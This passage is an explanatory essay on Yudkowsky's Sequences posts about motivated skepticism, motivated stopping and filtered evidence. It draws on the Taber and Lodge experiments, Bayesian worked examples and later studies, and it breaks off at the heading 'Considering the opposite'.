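# The Sequences on motivated skepticism: rules for ending a search, facing weak points and weighing evidence

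## The experiments on unequal scrutiny and the rules Yudkowsky proposed

Motivated skepticism means demanding more proof of a claim because one does not want it to be true, and motivated credulity means demanding less because one does. Psychologists treat both as forms of motivated reasoning, in which wanting a particular conclusion affects how a person gathers and judges evidence. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, wrote several blog posts on the subject. They are now part of the Sequences, a large set of essays on reasoning that he posted mostly from 2006 to 2009 and later collected as a book.

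In the posts, Yudkowsky proposes four rules for catching motivated skepticism in oneself: to notice when and why you stop looking for evidence, to think about the objection to your belief that hurts most, not to expect in advance that an inquiry will move you in a chosen direction, and to ask how the evidence was selected before it reached you. Such a rule can be mathematically sound but target an error that few people make, or target one that people make constantly but not help them. The soundness of a rule, the frequency of the error and the usefulness of the remedy therefore each need their own evidence.

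### Rating arguments about guns and affirmative action

Yudkowsky drew on experiments by two political scientists at Stony Brook University, reported in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006). Taber and Lodge recruited students from introductory politics courses, 126 for a first study and 136 for a second, and gave them course credit for a session of under an hour. The issues were affirmative action and gun control. Each student answered six questions about where they stood on an issue and four about how strongly they felt, then rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The arguments came from campaigners including the National Rifle Association, the NAACP and the two main parties. The researchers edited them to a similar length and reading level, and on average students rated them about equally strong.

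To counter bias, Taber and Lodge repeatedly told students that they should set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students afterwards. Students still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge measured this effect with a regression slope, putting both the student's attitude toward the policy and the student's net rating (arguments for, minus arguments against) on a scale from 0 to 1. A slope of 0.4 means that the net rating differs by four tenths of its range between the most hostile attitude and the most favorable one.

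| Issue and study | All students | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, study 1 | 0.42* | −0.23 | 0.67* |
| Gun control, study 1 | 0.47* | 0.69* | 0.63* |
| Affirmative action, study 2 | 0.38* | 0.26 | 0.51* |
| Gun control, study 2 | 0.33* | 0.10 | 0.48* |

An asterisk marks a slope whose difference from zero is statistically significant. "Knowledgeable" refers to the score on a 17-item politics quiz, with questions such as what proportion of Congress is needed to override a presidential veto.

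In three of the four rows, the bias is large among the students who knew most and undetectable among those who knew least. The exception is gun control in the first study, where the least knowledgeable students were just as biased. Each third held only 17 to 24 students. The finding that people rate their own side's arguments higher is therefore better supported than the claim that knowledge makes this bias worse.

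A computer also timed the students without their knowledge. On average they spent one or two seconds longer on an argument against their own side, a gap just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Among the knowledgeable and the strongly committed, the gap was four to seven seconds, or 25 to 50 percent more time. In the second study, students wrote down their thoughts on four of the arguments. They wrote far more thoughts about arguments against their own side than about arguments for it, and nearly all of the thoughts about opposing arguments disparaged them. In many comments, students expressed only like or dislike of what they had just read, though the instructions had explicitly asked them to set those feelings aside.

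Another task let students choose what to read. On the issue they had not rated, they saw a board of sixteen hidden arguments, each labeled with its source, and could open eight. Knowledgeable students chose 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from their own side. The average knowledgeable opponent of stricter gun control opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

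Finally, Taber and Lodge compared attitudes before and after the experiment and found that some groups had moved further apart. Psychologists had long expected this of people who read a balanced set of arguments, but had mostly failed to find it when they measured attitudes directly instead of asking people whether they had changed. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments on affirmative action, supporters ended up more in favor and opponents more against, by about 27 percent on average. Students who had handled the arguments evenhandedly showed no significant shift of this kind, so the shift was associated with biased handling.

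Some participants who resisted an argument may have been rational. Taber and Lodge grant that a carefully formed attitude may deserve more trust than a new message from a political opponent with something to gain. They think skepticism becomes bias when it is unreasonably resistant to change, and especially when it leads a person to avoid information. They add that experiments may be unable to show where this happens.

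### Knowledge as ammunition

The result about knowledgeable students is the one that troubled Yudkowsky. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) he extends it from knowledge of politics to knowledge of bias itself. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident has a new reason to dismiss any expert he dislikes. Yudkowsky once told his mother that experts who say they are 99 percent confident are right only about 70 percent of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply this evenhandedly, including to herself. She answered that this was great and she would use it all the time.

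Yudkowsky gives two other cases. One acquaintance cited the poor record of experts, then confidently gave an elaborate forecast of his own. Another had heard from Yudkowsky about clever people who use their intelligence to defend what they already think. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, this man accused him of being such a "sophisticated arguer" without pointing to a particular flaw. Yudkowsky calls such a reply a Fully General Counterargument. It can be used equally well against any claim, true or false, so it doesn't help tell them apart. As a result, he now tries never to mention overconfidence to an audience before explaining motivated skepticism.

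Taber and Lodge's experiment cannot show that a lesson on biases would make a given person more biased, as Yudkowsky warns it might. They tested what students already knew about American politics and compared those who knew more with those who knew less, without teaching them anything. Students who follow politics closely probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Yudkowsky's evidence for the effect of learning about biases comes from his mother and two acquaintances. The experiment also doesn't show that ignorance is better. The less informed students held positions just as extreme as the others, and Taber and Lodge attribute their milder bias to a lack of motive and means for defending those positions.

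Part of what makes the warning striking is a contrast with an ideal reasoner, whom Yudkowsky calls a Bayesian. A Bayesian gives every claim a probability and revises it by a fixed formula, Bayes' rule, as evidence comes in. The probability before a piece of evidence is the prior and the probability after it is the posterior. A coin from one of the later posts, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), will serve as an example. It is equally likely to be one of two kinds, the first landing heads two times in three and the second one time in three. The prior for the heads-favoring kind is therefore 1/2. You flip it once and see heads. The rule weighs each kind by how probable it made that result:

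posterior = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

The formula has no term for what you would like the coin to be. A reasoner who follows it can expect free information to improve decisions or leave them unchanged. People who can hurt themselves with a true fact about experts are evidently not following the formula.

The formula also distinguishes motivated skepticism from reasonably asking for more evidence when a claim is improbable. If only one coin in a hundred favored heads, a single head would raise the probability that your coin did from 1 percent to about 2 percent, and you would be right to ask for many more flips before believing it. LessWrong Wiki's *Motivated skepticism*, an entry on the community site that grew up around the essays, blurs this distinction by defining the mistake as extra skepticism toward claims "that you don't like (or intuitively disbelieve)". Intuitive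 disbelief may simply be a low prior, which would justify asking for more evidence in a way that dislike does not. The distinction also limits what the political experiments can show, because being for or against gun control is not a probability, and the ratings cannot show how far a Bayesian in the students' place would have moved.

In 1991, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich offered an explanation of how people can apply two standards and still feel fair. He and his Cornell University colleagues Dawson and Regan restated it in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002). They wrote that people tend to ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. Since all but the wildest claims have some support, the answer to the first question is nearly always yes, and the answer to the second is nearly always no because almost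 any body of evidence has some flaw. A person can answer both honestly and still end up believing whatever is pleasant. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction between evidence that allows a conclusion and evidence that compels it.

The stricter question can lead to better reasoning. Dawson and colleagues gave 44 students a logic puzzle that most people fail because they look only for cases that fit a rule. The students first learned from a questionnaire whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their feelings were. They then had to say which two of four cards would test the rule that everyone in one of those categories had died early. The correct choice includes the card of a person who died late, which most people overlook. Students whose own category was said to die early had a motive to disbelieve the rule, and 46 percent of them chose correctly,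 compared with 10 percent of the others. The fault in motivated skepticism is that people don't examine welcome claims as strictly.

### When to stop looking

Gilovich's questions concern evidence that a person already has. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), Yudkowsky extends the idea to the search for evidence. He observes that most experiments give people a fixed set of options or arguments, which life seldom does. Someone buying a house looks at one, then at another, and compares them. The buyer also reconsiders how much a short commute matters and how much money is available, and picks the next house to visit. The buyer alone decides when to stop looking. A hidden reason for liking the current favorite is also a hidden reason to stop, which Yudkowsky calls motivated stopping. He uses the term motivated continuation for the opposite case, in which a hidden reason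 for rejecting the favorite makes one more viewing seem prudent.

Continuation is the harder of the two to catch because seeking more evidence looks like a virtue. Yudkowsky objects that evidence is often expensive and slow to gather, and that a person who waits for it is refusing to use the evidence already available. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who denied that anyone had shown smoking to cause lung cancer. Yudkowsky adds that one can always change one's mind later. He acknowledges that this is in tension with the advice to keep an open mind, but replies that an hour's discussion without conclusions differs from ten years spent waiting for another $20 million study.

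Yudkowsky offers a warning sign for each error. He suspects motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion and ends the search while more evidence is still quick and easy to get, such as by visiting a website, considering a reply to the counterargument, or spending five minutes by the clock trying to think of a better option. He suspects motivated continuation when the evidence leans in a direction someone dislikes and they call for more before doing anything uncomfortable, knowing that it is hard to get and will not arrive soon, unlike something they could look up in the next half hour.

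A reader commenting on the post gave an example of the first error. An experimenter called Lazzarini estimated π by dropping needles on a ruled surface and counting how many crossed a line. He got six correct decimal places, far more than such a method should yield. According to the reader, he worked in batches of a size that could produce the fraction 355/113, which is very close to π, and stopped when it came up. Another batch would have taken little effort but would have made the estimate less accurate.

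The time and money a check takes are sensible things to watch. Taber and Lodge argue that people are largely unaware of how strongly their existing attitudes influence them, so a rule that said only "notice when you are comfortable" would ask people to notice something they are especially bad at noticing. An undone ten-minute check is a plain fact that a friend can point out. The signs do not prove bias, though. Sometimes the expensive study is the one that would settle the matter, and a person with an unwelcome preliminary result may be right to wait for it.

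Yudkowsky offers an analogy for the claim that people stop and continue in this way, but he names no experiment. The board of sixteen arguments comes close to a test, but every student opened exactly eight, so it showed which arguments they chose but not when they would have stopped. Experiments published in 1992 by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez bear on the question more directly. Dawson and colleagues cite them for the claim that people cut their search short when a conclusion pleases them.

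### The objection that hurts

*Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points* (2007) describes how a person can search for a long time without examining the weak points that matter. It opens with the funeral of Yudkowsky's great-grandmother, who had died in her nineties after a long and cruel decline. Her son, Yudkowsky's grand-uncle, had cared for her for years. He told the mourners that God had called his mother back piece by piece, first her memory, then her speech, and finally her smile. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, because the believers he knew credited God with the birth of a healthy daughter but did not think of God when a child was stillborn. The grand-uncle had broken this unspoken rule, and left the religion not long afterwards.

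Yudkowsky describes Modern Orthodox Judaism as allowing doubt. A rabbi may well give a sermon on the conflict between seven days of creation and a universe 13.7 billion years old, because he has a clever way to resolve it. He might say that the ancient Israelites had no word for "billion" and that the first light stands for the Big Bang. The same scripture later tells how God killed the firstborn sons of Egypt to make Pharaoh release his slaves, though an all-powerful God could simply have moved the slaves out of the country. Everyone in the congregation knows this story, which they read each year and which gives Passover its name. Yet Yudkowsky says that when educated believers question their faith, they think about the seven days and avoid the killing of the firstborn.

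Yudkowsky's explanation is that people attack their own beliefs only where they know they can defend them. Rehearsing a familiar answer to a familiar objection feels good and strengthens the belief. He grants that there are also replies to the story of the firstborn, probably a dozen, but his claim is about which objections come to mind unprompted. People avoid the painful ones by instinct, as they avoid touching a hot stove.

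Yudkowsky's remedy is to face a belief's weak points deliberately. He advises anyone doubting a cherished belief to close their eyes and think about whatever hurts most, and to return to any objection they notice themselves flinching from. They should then ask what intelligent people who disagree would say to their first reply, and to their second. This last step may be the most useful, because the students in the political experiments spent extra time on unwelcome arguments but used it to argue against them. Facing an objection therefore achieves little if one stops at the first comforting answer. To give readers courage, Yudkowsky quotes lines by the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin that end, "People can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it."

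All of this rests on personal observation. The grand-uncle is one man, and Yudkowsky tells his story knowing how it ended. Believers who have looked hard at the killing of the firstborn and kept their faith would be evidence against his view, and he does not look for them. How painful an objection is also differs from how strong it is. The story of the firstborn is a serious objection to the goodness of God but a much weaker one to his existence, while the age of the universe is strong evidence against a literal reading of Genesis whether or not it upsets anyone. A person has probably not examined the objections that hurt, but still has to judge how strong they are.

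The other two rules come from probability theory. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky states the theorem that the probability-weighted average of a reasoner's possible posteriors must equal the prior. He concludes that nobody can plan an inquiry and legitimately expect it to strengthen a belief. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, he argues that when someone has chosen which true facts to report, the listener must take into account how they were chosen. Of the five posts, only *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* cites an experiment.

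## What probability theory requires

Conservation of expected evidence takes two lines to prove. Let H be a claim and E something you might observe that bears on it. P(H) is the prior, P(H|E) is the posterior if you observe E, and P(H|not E) is the posterior if you don't. E either happens or it doesn't, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(H|E)P(E), and the other term splits in the same way. Therefore

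P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely you are to end up with it. The proof also works for more than two possible observations if exactly one of them will occur.

Suppose you are 90 percent sure that an old car won't start because its battery is flat. With a flat battery the headlights would be dim 95 percent of the time, and with some other fault they would be dim 50 percent of the time. The chance of seeing dim headlights is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905. If they are dim, your confidence rises to 0.855/0.905, or about 0.945. If they are bright, it falls to 0.045/0.095, or about 0.474. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.905 × 0.945 + 0.095 × 0.474 = 0.90, your original confidence.

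You will very probably gain a little confidence, but you may lose a lot. The gain and the loss, each multiplied by its probability, both come to about 0.04. This is what Yudkowsky means in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* when he writes that every expectation of evidence comes with an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence. He finds this restful, because there is no point in planning how to explain away a bad result. If you decided that bright headlights would prove little, since a flat battery leaves them bright 40 percent of the time, bright headlights would lower your confidence only to 0.878, but dim ones would raise it only to 0.915.

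### Witches and saboteurs

Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who heard the confessions of many of the condemned in German witch trials, described judges who broke this law at almost every step. *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting*, an extract from a book he published anonymously in 1631, follows the case of a poor woman he calls Gaia. The judges count an immoral life as evidence of witchcraft, but they also count a virtuous one, because witches try to look virtuous. In prison, they take fear as a sign of a guilty conscience and calm as the boldness typical of witches. If a woman runs away after hearing that someone has denounced her, they treat that as proof of guilt, and they do the same if she stays, since the devil must be holding her there. They even count a successful defense against Gaia, on the grounds that she could not be so eloquent unless she were a witch.

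Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Gaia is a witch, and says he would raise it to 20 percent whether she was afraid or calm. His average posterior is then 20 percent, however likely she is to be afraid. By the theorem, he should have been at 20 percent before he looked at her, and he learned nothing by looking. Yudkowsky points out that people at any one trial hear only one branch of each dilemma, which can sound reasonable by itself, while Spee attended enough trials to hear both. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

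Two opposite observations can both support a claim if a third observation is possible. If witches were always either unusually wicked or unusually pious, either extreme would be evidence that a woman was a witch, and an ordinary life would be evidence that she was not. Spee's judges did not treat any kind of life as evidence of innocence.

Yudkowsky's other example dates from February 1942, eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when many Americans suspected their Japanese American neighbors of forming a fifth column, a hidden group ready to help an invader. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California and later Chief Justice of the United States, told a congressional committee that he disagreed with people who inferred from the absence of sabotage that nobody was planning any. In the passage printed in *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942), he calls the absence "the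 most ominous sign in our whole situation" and says it convinces him, perhaps more than any other factor, that an attack is coming on a set date. In *Some Recollections of, and Reflections on, 1942*, the Japanese American civil rights leader Mike Masaoka quotes more of the testimony, including Warren's warning that an "invisible deadline" was approaching.

Yudkowsky replies that if the absence of sabotage is evidence for a fifth column, then sabotage would have to be evidence against one. This reply may be unfair to Warren, who seems to have been thinking of one large, coordinated attack. Small acts of sabotage would give such a plan away, so the plotters would avoid them.

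An example with invented figures shows the limits of this defense. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of no fifth column, a 5 percent chance of one that commits small acts of sabotage whenever it can, and a 5 percent chance of one that is waiting to carry out a large attack. The small-scale saboteurs would have had only a 20 percent chance of doing nothing by February, while in the other two cases there would certainly have been no sabotage by then. After a winter without sabotage, the probability of a waiting fifth column rises from 5 percent to 5.2 percent. The probability of no fifth column rises by the same factor, to about 94 percent, and the probability of a fifth column of either kind falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

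Warren could therefore have said correctly that the lack of sabotage made a large attack slightly more likely. But it would favor a waiting fifth column over none at all only if loyal residents were more likely to commit sabotage than a fifth column that was waiting. The invasions of France, Denmark and Norway, which Warren used as a comparison, might show that attackers wait for the right date, but they don't show that loyal people commit more sabotage than waiting attackers do.

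### Two misreadings

The theorem concerns the average change in a belief, which depends on the size of each possible change as well as its direction. You can therefore sometimes predict which way a belief will move, though people often take the theorem to mean that you can't. Abram Demski corrects this misreading in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), an essay on the same community site. If you believe a universal law, any day might bring a counterexample that destroys your belief, and every day without one should strengthen it slightly. You can be as confident that your belief will rise as you are in the law itself. In the car example, the chance of a rise was 90.5 percent.

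The philosopher Ian Wells gives a starker example in *Evidence and Rationalization*. Two planes, A and B, carry 50 passengers each, and exactly one of the 100 people has a bomb. You may have one randomly chosen passenger on plane A scanned before you decide which plane to board. You can be 99 percent sure that the scan will find nothing and give you a tiny reason to prefer plane A, since the probability that the bomb is on A would fall from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, the scan finds the bomb and the probability rises to 100 percent. It is therefore reasonable to predict that an inquiry will probably support your view, as long as you also expect that a failure to support it would weaken it in proportion.

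The other misreading takes "not E" to mean receiving the opposite message. When you learn something from a person or a test, E is that you received a certain message, and "not E" is only that you did not receive it. Demski argues that a yes can therefore be evidence as long as silence was possible, even if a no was not. He sometimes looks around and seriously checks whether he is dreaming, and he always concludes that he is awake. Having carried out the check is still good evidence that he is awake, he says, because he almost never manages to do it in a dream.

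Silence must then count as evidence, but how much depends on how surprising it is. If a friend has promised to tell you whenever she hears a compliment about you, a month without a word slightly suggests that she has heard none, and suggests even less if she rarely calls. For the same reason, Demski rejects the rule that people who cannot give a reason for a belief must be wrong. Some people know things they cannot put into words, so their failure to explain is unsurprising and is only weak evidence against the belief.

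### Reasoners who cannot tell what they have learned

The proof assumes that after looking you know which of the possible observations you have made. Some philosophers doubt that you always do. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines that you want evidence of your popularity. You ask a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if people like you, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. On one theory of perception, seeing a wall that is red gives you conclusive evidence that it is red. If the light fools you, you get no evidence and no hint that you are being fooled. If you began 50 percent confident that people like you, you would either become certain or stay at 50 percent, for an average of 75 percent. Salow finds it absurd that anyone could learn of their popularity this way, and concludes that the theory is wrong. You learn only that the wall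 looks red, which you already knew it would.

In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das works out what follows from keeping the theory. In his example, you look at a wall and smell it, and your confidence that it is red and made of sandalwood rises whether or not it is. When facing some bets, you would then do better to refuse free evidence, which an ordinary Bayesian reasoner never has reason to do.

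*Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) has a more everyday example. You see some letters and blanks and have seven seconds to judge whether an English word fits. There is a 50 percent chance that one does, and if so you find it half the time. When you find it, you should be certain that a word fits. When you don't, you may still have picked up a faint sense that the letters look like a word, without being sure whether you have. Dorst supposes that the right confidence after a failed search is 2/3 if there is a word and 1/3 if there isn't. Your average confidence after searching is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.58, up from 0.5 before the search. A standard Bayesian would go to 1/3 after every failed search and average exactly 0.5.

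Dorst argues that such a predictable shift can be rational, because his posteriors are never further from the truth than the standard ones and are sometimes closer. If he is right, the theorem applies firmly to coin flips and recorded results, but less certainly to judgments about whether an argument has a flaw you haven't found. The judges in Spee's account would still have no excuse, because they could clearly see whether Gaia was afraid.

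### The harm in stopping early

Motivated stopping looks like a plan for strengthening a belief. If the theorem rules out such plans, the harm in stopping early is not obvious.

The coin from the earlier example is equally likely to favor heads or tails by 2 to 1. Each head doubles the odds that it favors heads, and each tail halves them. Someone who wants it to favor heads decides to keep flipping until the posterior probability that it does reaches 8/9 (odds of 8 to 1), which happens as soon as heads lead tails by three.

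If the coin favors heads, the lead of three will eventually come, but if it favors tails, it may never come. With a coin that favors tails, let r be the chance that heads ever gain a lead of one. The first flip gives that lead if it is a head, and after a tail heads must gain one twice, so r = 1/3 + 2/3 × r². The relevant solution is r = 1/2. A lead of three requires three such gains, which have a chance of 1/8. The plan therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 0.5625.

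Of the people who stop, 0.5/0.5625 = 8/9 are right, which matches their confidence. The others go on flipping while their posterior sinks toward zero. The average posterior over everyone is 0.5625 × 8/9 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the prior. The theorem limits all such plans. If you start at probability a, your chance of ever reaching a higher probability b is at most a/b, because otherwise the average posterior would be above a.

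Even a stopping rule that is certain to end with a favorable-looking result can't guarantee evidence for the favored conclusion. Salow considers a coin that is either fair or biased toward heads, and a person who tosses it until heads outnumber tails. That will happen eventually with either coin, but 50 heads and 49 tails is better evidence of a fair coin than of a biased one. If the biased coin lands heads twice as often as tails, stopping on the first, third or fifth toss slightly favors bias, and stopping on the seventh or later favors fairness.

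A perfect updater who stops early therefore loses accuracy without becoming too optimistic on average. One in nine updaters who stop at 8/9 confidence is wrong about the coin and would have found out by flipping more. That can be a serious loss when flips take little effort, so an easy check left undone is a sensible warning sign.

People who update imperfectly can do much worse. Suppose someone gives each unwelcome tail half its proper weight, so that two tails are needed to cancel one head. A coin that favors tails lands on average two tails for every head, so the person's odds wander up and down without any long-run trend. They will eventually reach 8 to 1, though it may take an enormous number of flips. With unlimited patience, everyone who weighs the flips this way ends up at least 8/9 sure that the coin favors heads, and only half of them are right. The stopping rule was harmless on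 average until it was combined with unequal weighing. Salow mentions a deliberate version of the same trick, which biases a person's belief without biasing the evidence. Someone who prints the case for a belief in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans may well come away believing it.

Bias can also enter before the next piece of evidence arrives. A shopkeeper says there is an 80 percent chance his business made a profit, but he leaves the accountant's letter unopened because he expects it to lower his confidence to 50 percent. By the theorem, his confidence now should equal the confidence he expects to have, on average, after reading the letter, so it should already be 50 percent. By leaving the letter unopened, he holds on to a belief that is no longer his best estimate. Yudkowsky's advice to "sit back and relax" while waiting for evidence is good for someone whose present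 belief already takes into account what they expect to find.

### Evidence that someone has selected

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Yudkowsky considers evidence that you hear from someone who chooses what to tell you. His example is a salesman, the "clever arguer", who is paid to get you to buy a closed box. There might be a diamond inside, or nothing. The salesman must not lie, but he can leave out whatever he likes. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one than empty boxes are. If you treated each of his statements as something you had happened to notice yourself, he could make you believe almost anything, given enough signs to choose from.

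Yudkowsky's solution is to update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this. He flips the 2-to-1 coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, he says, depending on how he chose what to report. Three possible methods give three very different answers:

| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favors heads |
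|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | 0.889 |
| Picked three heads at random, if there were at least three | 0.587 |
| Reported every head | 0.059 |

With the first method, you have seen three heads, for odds of 8 to 1. With the last, you have also learned that the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16. With the middle method, you learn little more than that there were at least three heads. That happens 99.7 percent of the time with a coin that favors heads and 70.1 percent of the time with one that favors tails, so the report is only weak evidence that the coin favors heads.

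The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works in the same way. You pick the first of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens the second to show an empty room. What you should infer from the empty room depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't pick, the third door now has a 2/3 chance of hiding the money and you should switch. If he always opens the second door, whatever is behind it, the other two are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when your first choice was right, you should stay.

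The coin also shows how to weigh what an advocate tells you. Suppose you know that the speaker wants you to believe the coin favors heads and will report every head he has. A coin that favors heads gives him between six and seven on average, and one that favors tails gives him between three and four. If he reports seven, you should be 94 percent confident that it favors heads. If he reports five, you are back at even odds. If he reports only three, his report is strong evidence that the coin favors tails, even though each head he mentions is real and favors his side. Demski's general method is to work out how convincing a case you would expect, given how selectively the speaker is choosing, and update on the difference between that and the case you hear.

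Salow applies the same reasoning to a jury that has just heard a fairly compelling prosecution. The jurors knew the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts. If the case is about as strong as they would expect whether or not the defendant was guilty, they should not yet lean toward guilt. He uses a similar argument against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Before you open a one-sided book, you expect it to contain some facts that are awkward for the other side, and your view should allow for them. If the facts turn out weaker than you expected, the book should move you away from its conclusion.

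This is harder in practice than with a coin, because you need some idea of how good a case a skilled advocate could make for a false claim, and few people have heard enough such cases to know. One remedy is to hear an advocate on each side, as courts do, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one honest investigator when there are two boxes to choose between, but he notes that many real questions have more than two sides.

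He also notes that people could easily abuse this idea, because "That argument was filtered, so I can ignore it" is another Fully General Counterargument. If an opposing argument annoys you, he says, you are probably familiar with the dispute and already know the best arguments for your side. You then have no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding facts that favor it, so the blue stamp is still evidence. Caution is more appropriate when the subject is new to you and you have heard only one side.

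Demski made a more principled version of this error. After reading an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky introduced the clever arguer, Demski concluded that a listener should ignore an advocate's arguments and ask only what had caused the advocate to hold the view. If he had followed this policy consistently, he would have rejected a valid mathematical proof because its author had never tried to prove the opposite. He had treated proofs as an exception, but came to see them as the extreme case of something that also applies to weaker evidence. He had also been reluctant to argue for his own beliefs using reasons other than those that had originally persuaded him. He now thinks some selection is acceptable when you are arguing for what you believe and are not deliberately hiding anything, though he calls this conclusion uncomfortable and wishes he could draw a sharper line.

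## What experiments show about the errors and the remedies

### Stopping when the answer suits

A test for motivated stopping has to let people decide when they have seen enough, as Peter Ditto and David Lopez did in 1992. In one experiment, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, a blog about research on decisions, those who disliked the student turned over a few cards and stopped, while those who liked him kept looking for a reason to say something nice. In another, people took a supposed medical test and decided when it had finished. Those with an unwelcome result waited longer before deciding it was done and were more likely to repeat it.

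It takes almost no time or effort to wait a little longer or do a second test, so the people who got bad news weren't unreasonable to do so. By Yudkowsky's warning sign, we should suspect the people who got good news and skipped an easy check.

However, the participants may have overestimated the strength of each welcome card and so reached a confident conclusion sooner, without choosing when to stop. In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2020) tried to rule this out by telling people exactly how strong each piece of evidence was. They recruited 496 people, nearly all students, at the University of Bonn. Each chose between two options, x and y, one of which would take €4 from another participant. For about half of them, picked at random, x also paid the chooser €1.25. All of them knew at the start that x had a 35 percent chance of being the harmless option.

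Before choosing, participants could draw balls from a computerized box for free and for as long as they liked. White balls made up 60 percent of the box if x was harmless and 40 percent if it was not. After each draw, the screen showed the correct Bayesian probability. A hundred draws would have taken about half a minute and left them nearly certain, but the median participant drew five.

When most of the balls drawn so far were evidence that x was harmful, people who stood to gain from x were 25 percent less likely to stop at any given draw than people with nothing to gain. When most were evidence that x was harmless, they were 15 percent more likely to stop. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant (p = 0.03). Two white balls raise the probability that x is harmless only to 55 percent, so anyone who stopped there and took the money accepted a 45 percent chance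 of costing a stranger €4. Some participants could also skip the draws. Of those who stood to gain from x, 26 skipped them, and 25 of the 26 took the money. Of those with nothing to gain, 12 skipped them, and 10 of the 12 chose y, which was more likely to be harmless.

The selfish motive did not clearly hurt the strangers. Choosers spared them in 68 percent of cases when x paid and 73 percent when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The published version, by Chen and Heese (2026), also reports no evidence that the motive left others worse off. People who keep drawing after bad news learn more, which offsets some of the harm done by those who stop after good news.

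Chen and Heese interpret the pattern as a wish to feel moral while acting selfishly, but some of it could arise without that wish. Someone who valued a stranger's money as much as their own should take x once the chance that it is harmless passes 34 percent, because of the €1.25 payment. Without the payment, the threshold is 50 percent. One white ball raises the probability to 45 percent, which is enough for the paid person to take x but leaves the unpaid person nearly undecided. If both are slightly impatient, the paid person will stop sooner after good news, even without self-deception.

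A skipped check is a good sign that someone stopped too soon, but people often stop too soon without a motive. People with nothing to gain also drew a median of five balls, and 27 percent of them chose the harmful option. Neither pair of researchers tested the kind of motivated continuation that Yudkowsky illustrates with Fisher and smoking.

### Looking for the case that would refute a rule

The logic puzzle Dawson and colleagues used is the Wason selection task. The original version has four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. You choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. You need to turn over the E, because an odd number on its back would break the rule, and the 7, because a vowel on its back would break it. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. Most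 people choose the E but overlook the 7, and about one in five solves the puzzle. Offering money for the right answer doesn't help much.

In the experiment described earlier, students did far better when the rule implied that they would die early. They had to choose exactly two cards, which makes the puzzle easier, so Dawson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 80 students could choose any number. The students thought of stereotypes about groups they belonged to, and the experimenter turned one into a rule such as "All women are bad drivers." The four cards stood for a member of the group, a non-member, a person with the trait and a person without it. The correct choices were the member and the person without the trait.

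| Rule being tested | Correct, when it was about the student's own group | Correct, when it was about another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotype | 52% (of 31) | 16% (of 25) |
| Positive stereotype | 14% (of 14) | 20% (of 10) |

Almost everyone chose the card for the group member, so the difference came from whether they also chose the card for the person without the trait. Familiarity with the stereotype cannot explain this difference, because students did no better with flattering rules about their own group. Prior belief might explain it, since a woman who drives well knows of a counterexample before she looks at any cards, and earlier researchers had found that people do somewhat better with rules they already suspect are false. Prior belief is a less likely explanation for the first experiment, because chance decided whether the rule about early death applied to the student.

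These results support only part of Yudkowsky's account of weak points, in which people avoid the objections that hurt. Dawson and colleagues show that people search better when they want a rule to be false, but not that they search worse when they want it to be true. Students testing a flattering rule about themselves did about as badly as people usually do with letters and numbers, though 14 students are too few to detect a small difference. In the task with letters and numbers, most people overlook the number 7 even though it isn't painful to consider. Many weak points may therefore go unexamined simply because people don't naturally look for counterexamples.

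### Considering the opposite

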